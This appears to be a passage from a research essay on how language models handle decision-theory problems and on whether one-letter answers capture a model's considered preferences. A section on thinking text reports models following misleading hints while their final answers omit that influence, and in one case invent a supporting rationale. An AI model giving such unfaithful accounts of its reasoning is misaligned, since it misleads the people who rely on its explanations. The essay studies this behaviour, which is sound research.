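The Decision Theory Benchmark (DTBench) separates a model's understanding of such problems from its opinions about them. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the benchmark has 537 handwritten multiple-choice questions, most of them by the decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld. Of these, 407 test capability and have correct answers. The other 130 ask about attitudes, such as whether the model recommends one-boxing, and have no agreed answer.

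Kundu and colleagues give examples from the benchmark's dataset. One attitude question asks what an agent should do in a Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of itself. One capability question asks whether Alice should wear a sleep mask before facing a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes.

If Alice follows EDT, she has a reason to wear the mask. If she can see what is in the box, her choice gives her no further evidence about its contents, so she takes both boxes. The predictor foresees this and leaves the box empty. With the mask on, she would take one box, and the predictor would fill it.

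The best models now get nearly all the capability questions right. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* that Claude Fable 5 answered 98% correctly, compared with 40% for random guessing. Any other model with that score must agree with Fable on at least 96% of the questions, but the two could still differ by any amount on the attitude questions.

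Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.7, which Kundu and colleagues quote, reports that more capable models view EDT more favourably. The DTBench results show the same trend. Across all models tested, the correlation between capability scores and a preference for EDT's answers over CDT's is about 0.8. It is 0.97 among Anthropic's models and 0.55 among OpenAI's.

This is the best available evidence that better reasoning leads models towards one answer on an open question, but it comes from comparing different models. Among Anthropic's flagship models, release date predicts the preference just as well as capability does, so some other change between releases could be responsible. DTBench's developers also compared effort levels for recent models. Higher effort barely improved the capability scores, and the attitude results were too noisy to show whether more reasoning changes a model's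 preference.

Training can change whether a model cooperates with copies of itself. Suppose a developer trains a model on Prisoner's Dilemmas against its copies and scores each attempt by how well it does against the others. Whenever some attempts cooperate and others defect, the defectors score higher, so training reinforces defection. The model ends up scoring lower than it would have if all its attempts had cooperated.

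In a 2026 experiment, researchers trained Kimi K2.6 in this way. The trained model was 3.4 times as likely as before to name CDT as the correct theory, even in an abstract discussion. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 of its answers switched from favoring EDT to favoring CDT, and two switched the other way. The researchers chose conditions that would make the effect easy to produce, so ordinary commercial training may have a much smaller effect.

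Opus 4.7 strongly prefers EDT but does not always follow it. Emery Cooper, who checked DTBench's questions, examined 17 attitude questions on which the model did not fully side with EDT, excluding those that also tested something else. Cooper thinks EDT and FDT give the same answer on 13 of the 17, so a preference for FDT over EDT would not explain most of these departures.

One of the 13 resembles the smoking lesion puzzle, in which a genetic lesion causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, while smoking itself does no harm. CDT and FDT recommend smoking to anyone who enjoys it. A simple version of EDT recommends against it, because smoking is evidence of the lesion. Many defenders of EDT reply that the desire to smoke is already evidence of the lesion, so acting on it adds no further evidence.

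In the informal 2026 test, all six models that answered the smoking lesion problem, including Claude Opus 4.5, chose to smoke. But Claude Opus 4.7 chose the equivalent of not smoking in the DTBench question. We would expect this contrast if models recognise the famous puzzle but do not apply the same reasoning to an unfamiliar one, although the model versions differ and the questions differ in other ways too.

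### A Prisoner's Dilemma against a similar model

A Prisoner's Dilemma between similar agents has the same structure as Newcomb's problem. The other player's choice takes the place of the predictor's forecast, since one player's cooperation is evidence that the other will cooperate too. Kundu and colleagues tested how nine models respond to this evidence in a single-round game. Each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 points and the cooperator gets 0.

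The prompt told each model to maximise its own points. It also said that the other agent had the same information and made decisions in a way that was a given percentage similar to the model's own, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. Each model gave a probability for each action, and the researchers collected ten responses at each similarity level.

| Model | Response as stated similarity rises |
|---|---|
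| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B | Sharp move from full defection to full cooperation |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 | Gradual move from full defection to full cooperation |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | Also moves from full defection to full cooperation |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cooperation peaks at 70% when similarity is 80%, then falls to zero |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Defects at every level |
| GPT-4o | Mixes both actions at every level, with cooperation rising slowly |

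The first six models in the table reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80% similarity.

When the prompt did not mention similarity, all eight models other than GPT-4o defected almost every time, so all 28 pairs of these models agreed. When the prompt said that the partner was 100% similar, six of the eight cooperated and two defected, so only 16 of the 28 pairs (57%) agreed.

Different goals could explain some of the gaps between models in the earlier games. Here the prompt stated the goal, and the models differed in how they pursued it. When a language model labelled the written reasoning, its labels showed that maximising one's own points was an important consideration for every model, while concern for the players' total was mostly absent.

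GPT-5.4 mini's reasoning at 100% similarity is close to a textbook argument for CDT. The argument was that defecting earns more whatever the other player does, so both players would defect. This is consistent with the stated similarity, because two players who reason this way make the same choice. But each earns 1 point, while players who treat their choices as linked earn 2 each.

### Where cooperation starts to pay

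Models that do treat their choices as linked still need to decide what "60% similar" means. Most often, they assumed that the partner would copy their choice with probability s, the stated similarity, and would otherwise choose independently. Let q be the probability that the partner cooperates when choosing independently. The expected points are:

cooperate = 2s + (1 − s) × 2q

defect = s + (1 − s) × (1 + 2q)

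Subtracting the second from the first leaves 2s − 1, so cooperation pays when similarity is above 50%, whatever the value of q.

In a few responses, models assumed that a partner who did not copy them would do the opposite. At 80% similarity, Claude Haiku 4.5 calculated 1.6 points for cooperating and 1.4 for defecting, which fits that assumption. Under it, the expected points at similarity s are 2s for cooperating and 3 − 2s for defecting, so cooperating gives more points only when similarity is above 75%. Between 50% and 75%, two models could both follow EDT and calculate correctly but make opposite choices if only one of them made this assumption.

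The same model can also reach opposite conclusions from the same figures. In two responses at 50% similarity, Kimi K2.6 calculated that cooperating and defecting had the same expected value. It cooperated in one because mutual cooperation was attainable, and defected in the other because defection was safer if the similarity figure was slightly wrong.

In each problem, the evidence must be strong enough that Δ × G > C. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, G is what a player gains when the partner cooperates, and C is what the player gives up by cooperating.

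| Problem | G | C | Δ needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | 0.001 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, 10 points each for mutual cooperation | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, 5 points each for mutual cooperation | 5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, 2 points each for mutual cooperation | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Newcomb's problem with $1,001 | $1,001 | $1,000 | 0.999 |

Kundu and colleagues tested all three versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma. When the benefit of mutual cooperation rose to 5 or 10 points, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma cooperated almost fully at similarities of only 10% to 30%, roughly matching the predictions in the table. GPT-5.4 mini still always defected. Multiplying every payoff by 3 or 10, which leaves the threshold at 0.5, made no real difference to any model tested.

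The table also helps explain why a model might one-box but defect against a similar partner. *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* mentions pilot results in which models cooperated with a copy less readily than they one-boxed. A slight belief that the choices are linked is enough to favor one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, but favoring cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma with ordinary payoffs takes a strong one. But this can't explain why a model would defect if it accepts that its partner will certainly make the same choice, since Δ is then 1.

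### What more reasoning changed

All nine models reasoned in writing before they chose, with built-in reasoning set to low where the researchers could control it. The models that split six to two at 100% similarity had therefore all reasoned at least briefly.

Kundu and colleagues varied the amount of reasoning only for Gemini, using four settings. At the lowest setting, they also asked it to decide without writing out any reasoning. At every setting, Gemini defected at low similarity and cooperated at high similarity. The settings differed mainly in how abruptly it switched. With low effort, it moved from defection to cooperation over a wide range of similarity levels, while with high effort it switched sharply, as it should according to the calculation for a threshold of 50%.

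Gemini therefore did not need written reasoning to respond to similarity, which suggests that training had already given it this tendency. Extra reasoning made its choices more precise. If other models react similarly, those that use the 50% threshold would agree more closely with each other and disagree more sharply with models that use the 75% threshold or follow CDT. The experiment did not test this prediction, or whether GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 would start to cooperate if they reasoned longer.

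Some models' choices also depended on details that should not matter. Describing two agents as "30% different" is equivalent to describing them as "70% similar". Gemini and GPT-5.4 mini behaved much the same with either wording, but Claude always defected when the prompt described differences, and Gemma cooperated only when the difference was 0%. Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable.

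Adding a third player had a large effect too. In a public goods game, each player could contribute one unit, which returned half a unit to each of the three players. A contributor loses half a unit on their own contribution but gains half a unit for each other player who contributes. If each of the others copies the contributor with probability s, the expected net gain is s − 0.5, so the threshold is again 50%.

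Gemini contributed at high rates from 60% similarity upward, as it had in the two-player game. DeepSeek never contributed more than 42% of the time, Gemma contributed only at 100% similarity, and Claude stopped contributing altogether. Each contribution pays off separately in this game, so the threshold does not depend on the chance that both other players will contribute, which Kundu and colleagues note is only 25% at 50% similarity. DeepSeek and Gemma were less willing to cooperate than their two-player choices would imply.

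### Why agreement on other questions is a poor guide

In practice, someone would have to measure how similar two agents are. Kundu and colleagues did this for Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B, using 150 questions from each of four tests, which covered personality (TRAIT), moral choices, Newcomb-like problems and expert-level academic questions (Humanity's Last Exam).

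They first measured how often two models gave the same answer. They also had each model read another model's responses, without seeing its own answers to the test, and rate how similar the other model's decision-making was to its own. Nearly all the scores were between 62% and 99%. The exception was answer agreement on Humanity's Last Exam, where the questions are hard enough that models often give different answers.

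Even on that exam, models rated one another as highly similar when they read one another's reasoning. Their ratings were consistently lower when they saw only the answers. Similar-sounding explanations apparently led the models to overlook differences in their conclusions. The ratings also depended more on which model was judging than on which model it judged.

The five models then played the Prisoner's Dilemma with these scores in their prompts. In this game, the average payoff is 1 point plus the share of cooperative choices, so the cooperation rates below follow from the published payoffs.

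| Source of the questions | Measured answer agreement | Rating from answers and reasoning | Rating from answers only | Rating from reasoning only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personality | 71% | 63% | 40% | 80% |
| Moral choices | 73% | 73% | 67% | 70% |
| Newcomb-like problems | 43% | 55% | 71% | 62% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2% | 62% | 41% | 57% |

On Humanity's Last Exam, the models almost never cooperated when the similarity score measured how often their answers matched, but they usually did when they scored similarity by reading each other's reasoning. The highest cooperation rate in the table, 80%, would result if GPT-5.4 mini always defected and the other four models always cooperated, with all five weighted equally. In that case, each of the four would earn nothing when playing GPT-5.4 mini, despite having rated it as similar.

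Models that agree on other questions can still choose differently in these games, and GPT-5.4 mini is the clearest example. It scored at least 62% for similarity to the other models on the personality, moral and Newcomb-like questions, but in the main experiment it defected regardless of how similar its partner was said to be. Most personality and moral questions do not depend on whether one's own choice is evidence about someone else's, so two models can give the same answers to all of them and still follow different decision theories.

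Even on relevant questions, a high agreement rate can be the wrong figure to use. The two models in the first section's example agreed on 84% of cases, but Δ was only 0.11 (91% against 80%). If those answers had been cooperation and defection, model A would have averaged 1.82 points by cooperating and 2.60 by defecting. Yet a prompt describing the partner as "84% similar" would have led six of the nine models to cooperate fully.

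The models were also poor at judging whether a similarity score was informative. In another version of the experiment, the prompt based the score on coin tosses or dice rolls from an outside process, so it contained no information about how either agent decides. Only DeepSeek and Gemma treated it as noise. Even so, when the score reached 100%, one of them cooperated about 25% of the time and the other about 67%. Gemini and Claude cooperated much as they did when the score came from a real test.

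## Whether an answer without reasoning shows a model's considered choice

Researchers who study what models prefer often ask them to answer with a single letter, because such answers are easy to collect and count. They may then describe the results as the model's values. Whether that is fair depends on what the model would have chosen after reasoning, and on what counts as a "considered" choice.

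### Three meanings of a considered choice

Let a(L, w, c) be the answer a model gives most often when it reasons at length L about a question with wording w in context c. For an instant answer, L is zero. A considered choice could then be any of three things:

- The answer after reasoning is a(L, w, c) for some stated L above zero, with the same wording and context.
- The stable answer is the one that stays the same as L increases and as w varies among wordings with the same meaning. Some questions may not have one.
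- The answer in deployment is the one the model gives where people actually use it, with the reasoning setting, instructions and task it has there.

An instant answer can match one of these but not another. Suppose an insurer runs a model in instant mode to decide which of two claims a person should review first. The model picks claim A instantly, so A is its answer in deployment, but its answer after brief reasoning is claim B. If the model returns to A after longer reasoning and keeps choosing it however the insurer words the question, A is also its stable answer. A researcher who tested only brief reasoning would have wrongly concluded that A was not stable.

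In real tests, an answer can fit one of these meanings but not another, since a model can reason before answering and still give way to further argument. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, Llama and Qwen reasoned in four steps before each moral judgement, yet most attempts to talk them out of that judgement succeeded.

### How steady agreement can hide changed answers

Suppose two models answer ten yes-or-no questions without reasoning and agree on seven. When they answer again with reasoning, both change their answers to the same three questions. On any of the three where they had agreed, they now agree on the opposite answer, and on any where they had disagreed, they have swapped answers. Agreement is still 70%, although each model has changed 30% of its answers.

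On yes-or-no questions, agreement changes only where exactly one of the two models flips. Let g be the share of questions on which such a flip ends a disagreement, and h the share on which it ends an agreement:

change in agreement = g − h

This is zero if the models always flip together or if g and h are equal. If one model flips on a share f₁ of the questions and the other on a share f₂, agreement can change by at most f₁ + f₂. Agreement therefore changes little when flips are rare, but it can also stay steady when flips are common.

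Models agreeing equally often with and without reasoning therefore doesn't justify eliciting their choices without it. In the example, instant answers show the same level of agreement as reasoned ones but differ from the considered answer on three questions in ten. Madur's five models had steady agreement and also flipped on only 1% to 9% of scenarios. The low flip rate, rather than the steady agreement, would justify using their instant verdicts.

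### Preferences collected one letter at a time

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, drew far-reaching conclusions from answers given without reasoning. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a set of 500, which ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid impact. They instructed the models to respond with only "A" or "B". They usually asked each question ten times and presented the options in both orders.

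They then treated the utility of each outcome as a draw from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². On this assumption, a model prefers x to y with probability:

P(x over y) = Φ[(μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)]

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the formula fits well, the model chooses as if it ranked every outcome on one scale. The formula fit larger models better. Circular preferences, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, fell below 1% in the largest models.

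More capable models also had more similar utilities, and Mazeika and colleagues suspect overlapping training data is the cause. The models converged on questions without a correct answer, and they wrote no reasoning before choosing. This fits the view that training determines the choice, though the evidence comes from comparing different models.

The results held up when the researchers translated the questions, added typing errors, changed the phrasing or the option labels, and put long software logs before the question. A stable answer must also hold up when the model reasons, but the researchers did not test this, and none of the models on their list is reasoning-trained.

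The nearest check used open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. The letter answers are therefore linked to freer choices, but the utilities did not predict a sizeable minority of those choices.

Reasoning could matter most for the paper's best-known results, its exchange rates. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. To obtain such figures, the researchers fitted the utility of N units of a good as a ln N + b. If two goods have the same a, then N units of the first are worth one unit of the second when:

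N = exp[(b₂ − b₁) / a]

A ratio of ten corresponds to a gap of about 2.3a between the two values of b, and changing that gap by 0.7a is enough to double or halve the ratio. Reasoning could therefore change the ratio greatly while leaving the ranking of outcomes almost intact.

Forced choices can also reflect how the options are labeled or ordered. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it picked option A in both orders, so a study that used only one order would have recorded a firm preference for whichever option was labeled A. It consistently chose $10,000 over the car, and the car over $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret "always A" as a way of expressing indifference, and they average the two orders to get an even split. This is plausible because the habit appears when the options are close in value.

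### The same kind of choice with reasoning off and on

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajavi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested six models in both modes on some of the same outcomes. They wrote seven versions of each outcome, ordered from worst to best, and had the models compare every version with 30 other outcomes. A model that prefers an average generator to some other outcome should also prefer an excellent generator to that outcome.

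Each set of comparisons gives seven win rates, one per version. Ajavi and colleagues count the set as orderly if the win rate never falls as the versions improve. They also test whether the model's choices show a statistically significant trend across the versions.

| Model | Orderly, reasoning off | Orderly, reasoning on | Clear trend, reasoning off | Clear trend, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
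| GPT-5.4 nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

Reasoning made five of the six models more orderly, and the researchers conclude that it makes models' values less incoherent. If so, answers given without reasoning make a model's considered preferences look less coherent than they are.

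Given the last two columns, part of the gain may come from models taking the same side at every version, which is closer to sharpening than to better-ordered values. A model that rejects all seven versions of the generator has seven win rates of zero. This set counts as orderly because the win rates never fall, but it shows no trend. Clear trends became rarer with reasoning in all six models, which fits this explanation. Counting only the sets in which the win rate changes would separate this effect from better-ordered values.

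Ajavi and colleagues also argue that reasoning brings out values a model already has rather than creating new ones, because the gains were small where coherence was worst. GPT-5.4, for instance, rose only from 7% to 10% on religion. But the final test had only one religious outcome, with 30 sets of comparisons, so the rise was from two sets to three.

The prompt asked for only a letter when reasoning was off and told the model to take its time when reasoning was on, so built-in thinking may not explain the whole difference. This matters less for someone who only wants to know whether one-letter answers match answers given after reasoning, since the two procedures usually differ in both prompt and mode.

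The paper does not report how often verdicts flipped or how often models agreed. For GPT-5.4 nano, the share of orderly sets rose by 32.9 points, so at least one win rate must have differed between modes in at least about a third of the sets. The range of the six models' orderliness scores also narrowed from 54 points to 22, but this does not show that their choices converged, because two models can each have well-ordered preferences and rank the same options in opposite orders.

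### Choices inside a task

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's preferences change with its task. The study gave five models the same choices, either with no task or as part of writing a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video blog script. The models could reason for up to 768 tokens before choosing.

In one experiment, the models judged 15 countries on questions such as which has better "vibes" and which is more democratic. For each model and question, the researchers compared the model's preferences between every pair of contexts. The preferences differed significantly in 37% of the 300 comparisons, while chance alone would produce about 5%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context, with 33 significant differences out of 60, and Llama-3.1-8B was the least, with 15.

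The models gave all these answers after reasoning, so an answer after reasoning may still differ from the answer in deployment. A second experiment covered 50 outcomes like those Mazeika and colleagues used. The ranking stayed broadly the same when the context changed, but exchange rates shifted by a median factor of 2.47. By the formula above, a change of only about 0.9a in the gap between two goods is enough to produce that shift.

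All five models ranked the richer countries of the Global North higher when asked the question without a task than they did on average across contexts, and lower than that average when writing a video blog. A question without a task is therefore one more context, and most users don't create it.

When Trhlik and colleagues repeated the experiments with one-letter answers, they found the same general patterns. Instant answers can therefore show the effect of context if the prompt supplies it. The shifts may not be changes in values, however. A model writing a video blog script may choose what suits the person who will read it aloud, which is part of writing the script well. Readers of the script get the same choice whether or not the model's values have changed.

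### Reasons before and after a moral choice

In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) tested whether models give different reasons before a choice than after it. They used 640 dilemmas in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and the model must decide whom to save. The model reasoned step by step before choosing in one condition, and chose first and explained afterwards in the other.

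Gemini 2.5 Flash sorted the reasons into eight consequentialist kinds, such as saving the most lives, and eight deontological kinds, such as protecting the vulnerable. Its labels agreed fairly well with manual ones. The shares below are calculated from the published gap between the two groups, averaged over all the models.

| | Choice first, reasons after | Reasoning first, choice after |
|---|---|---|
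| Consequentialist reasons | 61.5% | 52.6% |
| Deontological reasons | 38.5% | 47.4% |
| Score for saving the larger group | 0.64 | 0.79 |

Reasoning before the choice was more deontological, and less consequentialist, than explanations given afterwards. The abstract states that reasoning beforehand favours deontological principles, but consequentialist reasons were still slightly ahead on average. Deontological reasons led only in the dilemmas about gender and social status.

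The score in the last row is 1 for a model that always saves the larger group and 0 for one that always saves the smaller. Models that reasoned first saved more people, even though they appealed less to outcomes. The way reasons were classified explains some of this. The principle that all lives have equal value is classified as deontological, but it also favors saving the larger group, since five equal lives count for more than one. Models that cited this principle more often also tended to save the larger group more often.

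This is good evidence that an instant choice is not a substitute for one made after reasoning, at least in these dilemmas. Asking for an explanation afterwards does not solve the problem, because the model explains a choice it has already made and gives a different mix of reasons. The rise of 0.15 is a net change, so the number of individual choices that changed could be larger.

Reasoning does not always lean towards duty. Samway and colleagues compared six reasoning-trained models or modes with similar standard ones prompted to reason step by step. In five of the six pairs, the built-in reasoning contained a larger share of consequentialist reasons than the prompted reasoning.

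Scores for saving the larger group ranged from 0.58 to 0.95 among the standard models and from 0.87 to 1.00 among the reasoning models. The narrower range is weak evidence that reasoning makes models converge, because only the two Qwen 3 pairs compare the same model with thinking off and on, and those models already scored 0.92 and 0.95 with thinking off. Three of the other four reasoning models are DeepSeek R1 and two Llama models trained on its outputs, so any similarity among those three could come from that training as well as from reasoning.

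### Thinking text as a record of deliberation

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) compared the thinking text of 12 open-weight reasoning models with their final answers. The models answered multiple-choice questions that came with a misleading hint, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer key. They chose the wrong answer that the hint pointed to in 10,506 cases. Young searched the thinking text and the final answer in these cases for words connected with the hint.

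| Where the hint appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Thinking text only | 55.4% |
| Thinking text and final answer | 32.4% |
| Neither | 11.8% |
| Final answer only | 0.5% |

In more than half the cases, the thinking text acknowledged an influence that the final answer left out. The rate ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash.

Some final answers also contained invented reasons. On a question about diabetes and urinary catheters, DeepSeek-R1's thinking text contained a medical argument for option B, while the hint pointed to D. The final answer was D, with a supporting argument about diluted urine that was not in the thinking text.

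The 55.4% figure does not measure concealment. Many final answers were only a letter, with no explanation in which the model could have mentioned an influence. A search for words such as "pattern" and "source" can also match unrelated uses in a long text or miss a paraphrase. All the questions had correct answers, so the result does not show how often models omit influences on their moral or political choices.

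Thinking text is still better evidence of what influenced a choice than the explanation in the answer. But the model generates the thinking text too, and Young warns against treating it as a direct readout of the model's computation. In 11.8% of cases, the model followed the hint and neither the thinking text nor the answer contained any of the words. In earlier experiments that Young describes, models could still reach correct answers when researchers cut short or corrupted their reasoning, so the written steps don't always produce the answer.

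A long trace also doesn't show that the model chose on the merits. On an anatomy question, Step-3.5-Flash argued correctly for option A in its thinking text, noted that the answer key listed C, and settled on C. By the first meaning, C was its considered choice, even though its argument supported A. A question about values can contain similar cues about what the person asking wants to hear.

A model can also easily write convincing reasoning for an answer it has been given. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) gave GPT-5.4 survey questions with the answers that groups of people had chosen, and told it to write the private, first-person reasoning that led to each answer, for use as training data. A fluent argument for an answer is therefore weak evidence that the reasoning came before the answer.

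### When an instant answer is good enough

Instant answers do have advantages. They take less computation, which matters in large experiments. Ajavi and colleagues needed about 420,000 choices from each model. At the 2,639 reasoning tokens per call that Qwen averaged in Madur's experiment, one model would write about 1.1 billion tokens of reasoning. Where flips are rare, most of that reasoning would lead to the same choice as the instant answer. Instant answers are also what customers get if a company runs a model with thinking off.

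Reasoning can also introduce errors. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) estimates how strongly an option's position affects the choices of four small models, with and without a prompt to explain their reasoning first. An estimate of zero means that position has no effect.

| Model | Position bias, no chain of thought | Position bias, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.17 | 2.63 |
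| Ministral 3 8B | 0.38 | 1.52 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.72 | 2.13 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.31 | −1.14 |

The bias grew in three models and changed direction in the fourth, while the models' choices generally became more deterministic. The paper suggests that the reasoning may rationalise the bias. Larger models may not have this weakness, but the result shows that format habits can also affect answers given after reasoning, so researchers need to swap the order of the options both with and without reasoning.

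A stable choice is not necessarily a good one either. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) examines tests of social bias in which a model compares two options directly. Chain-of-thought prompting strengthened the models' preferences and made them vary less between different wordings of the prompt. These choices are more considered by the second meaning, but the more stable preference may be a stereotype. Researchers who want to predict a model's choices need to measure how stable those choices are, whatever the cause, but they cannot assume that longer reasoning leads to the choices good reflection would recommend.

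### What a measurement should report

Researchers who claim to measure a model's considered choices should state which meaning of "considered" they intend and ask the same models the same questions with and without reasoning. They should keep the wording and answer format as similar as possible between the two conditions and present the options in both orders. If the claim is about deployment, the prompt should include the task and instructions the model will have there.

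Researchers need to sample each model repeatedly with and without reasoning, because a model that doesn't consistently choose one option will sometimes give different answers by chance. Suppose a model chooses A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, with or without reasoning. If researchers collect one answer of each kind, the two will differ in 2 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 48%, of cases. The table shows how often a researcher would record a changed verdict even though reasoning had no effect.

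| Model's split in both modes | One answer per mode | Majority of 3 | Majority of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60/40 | 48% | 46% | 34% |
| 95/5 | 9.5% | 1.4% | Under 0.1% |

Taking the majority of repeated answers helps little when the model is nearly undecided. Studies should therefore publish how the answers split on each question. They should also run the model without reasoning twice, to compare how often its majority answer changes between those two runs with how often it changes when reasoning is turned on.

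The results should also report the average number of reasoning tokens for each model. Testing several lengths would show whether answers stabilize as reasoning gets longer, which the second meaning requires.

Researchers need to report flips alongside agreement. Four counts describe the agreement between a pair of models: the number of questions on which they agree in both modes, only in instant mode, only in thinking mode, and in neither. In the ten-question example, these counts are seven, zero, zero and three, the same as if reasoning had changed no answers, even though each model flipped on three questions. When most verdicts fall on one side, researchers should also report chance-corrected agreement for each mode.

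Researchers who cannot run every question twice can check a random sample. If n questions produce no flips, the 95% upper limit on the flip rate, f, satisfies (1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05, which makes f roughly 3/n. The limit is about 3% for 100 questions and about 1% for 300. It applies to the question set as a whole, and Madur's flips were concentrated in the disputed cases, so contested questions need their own sample.
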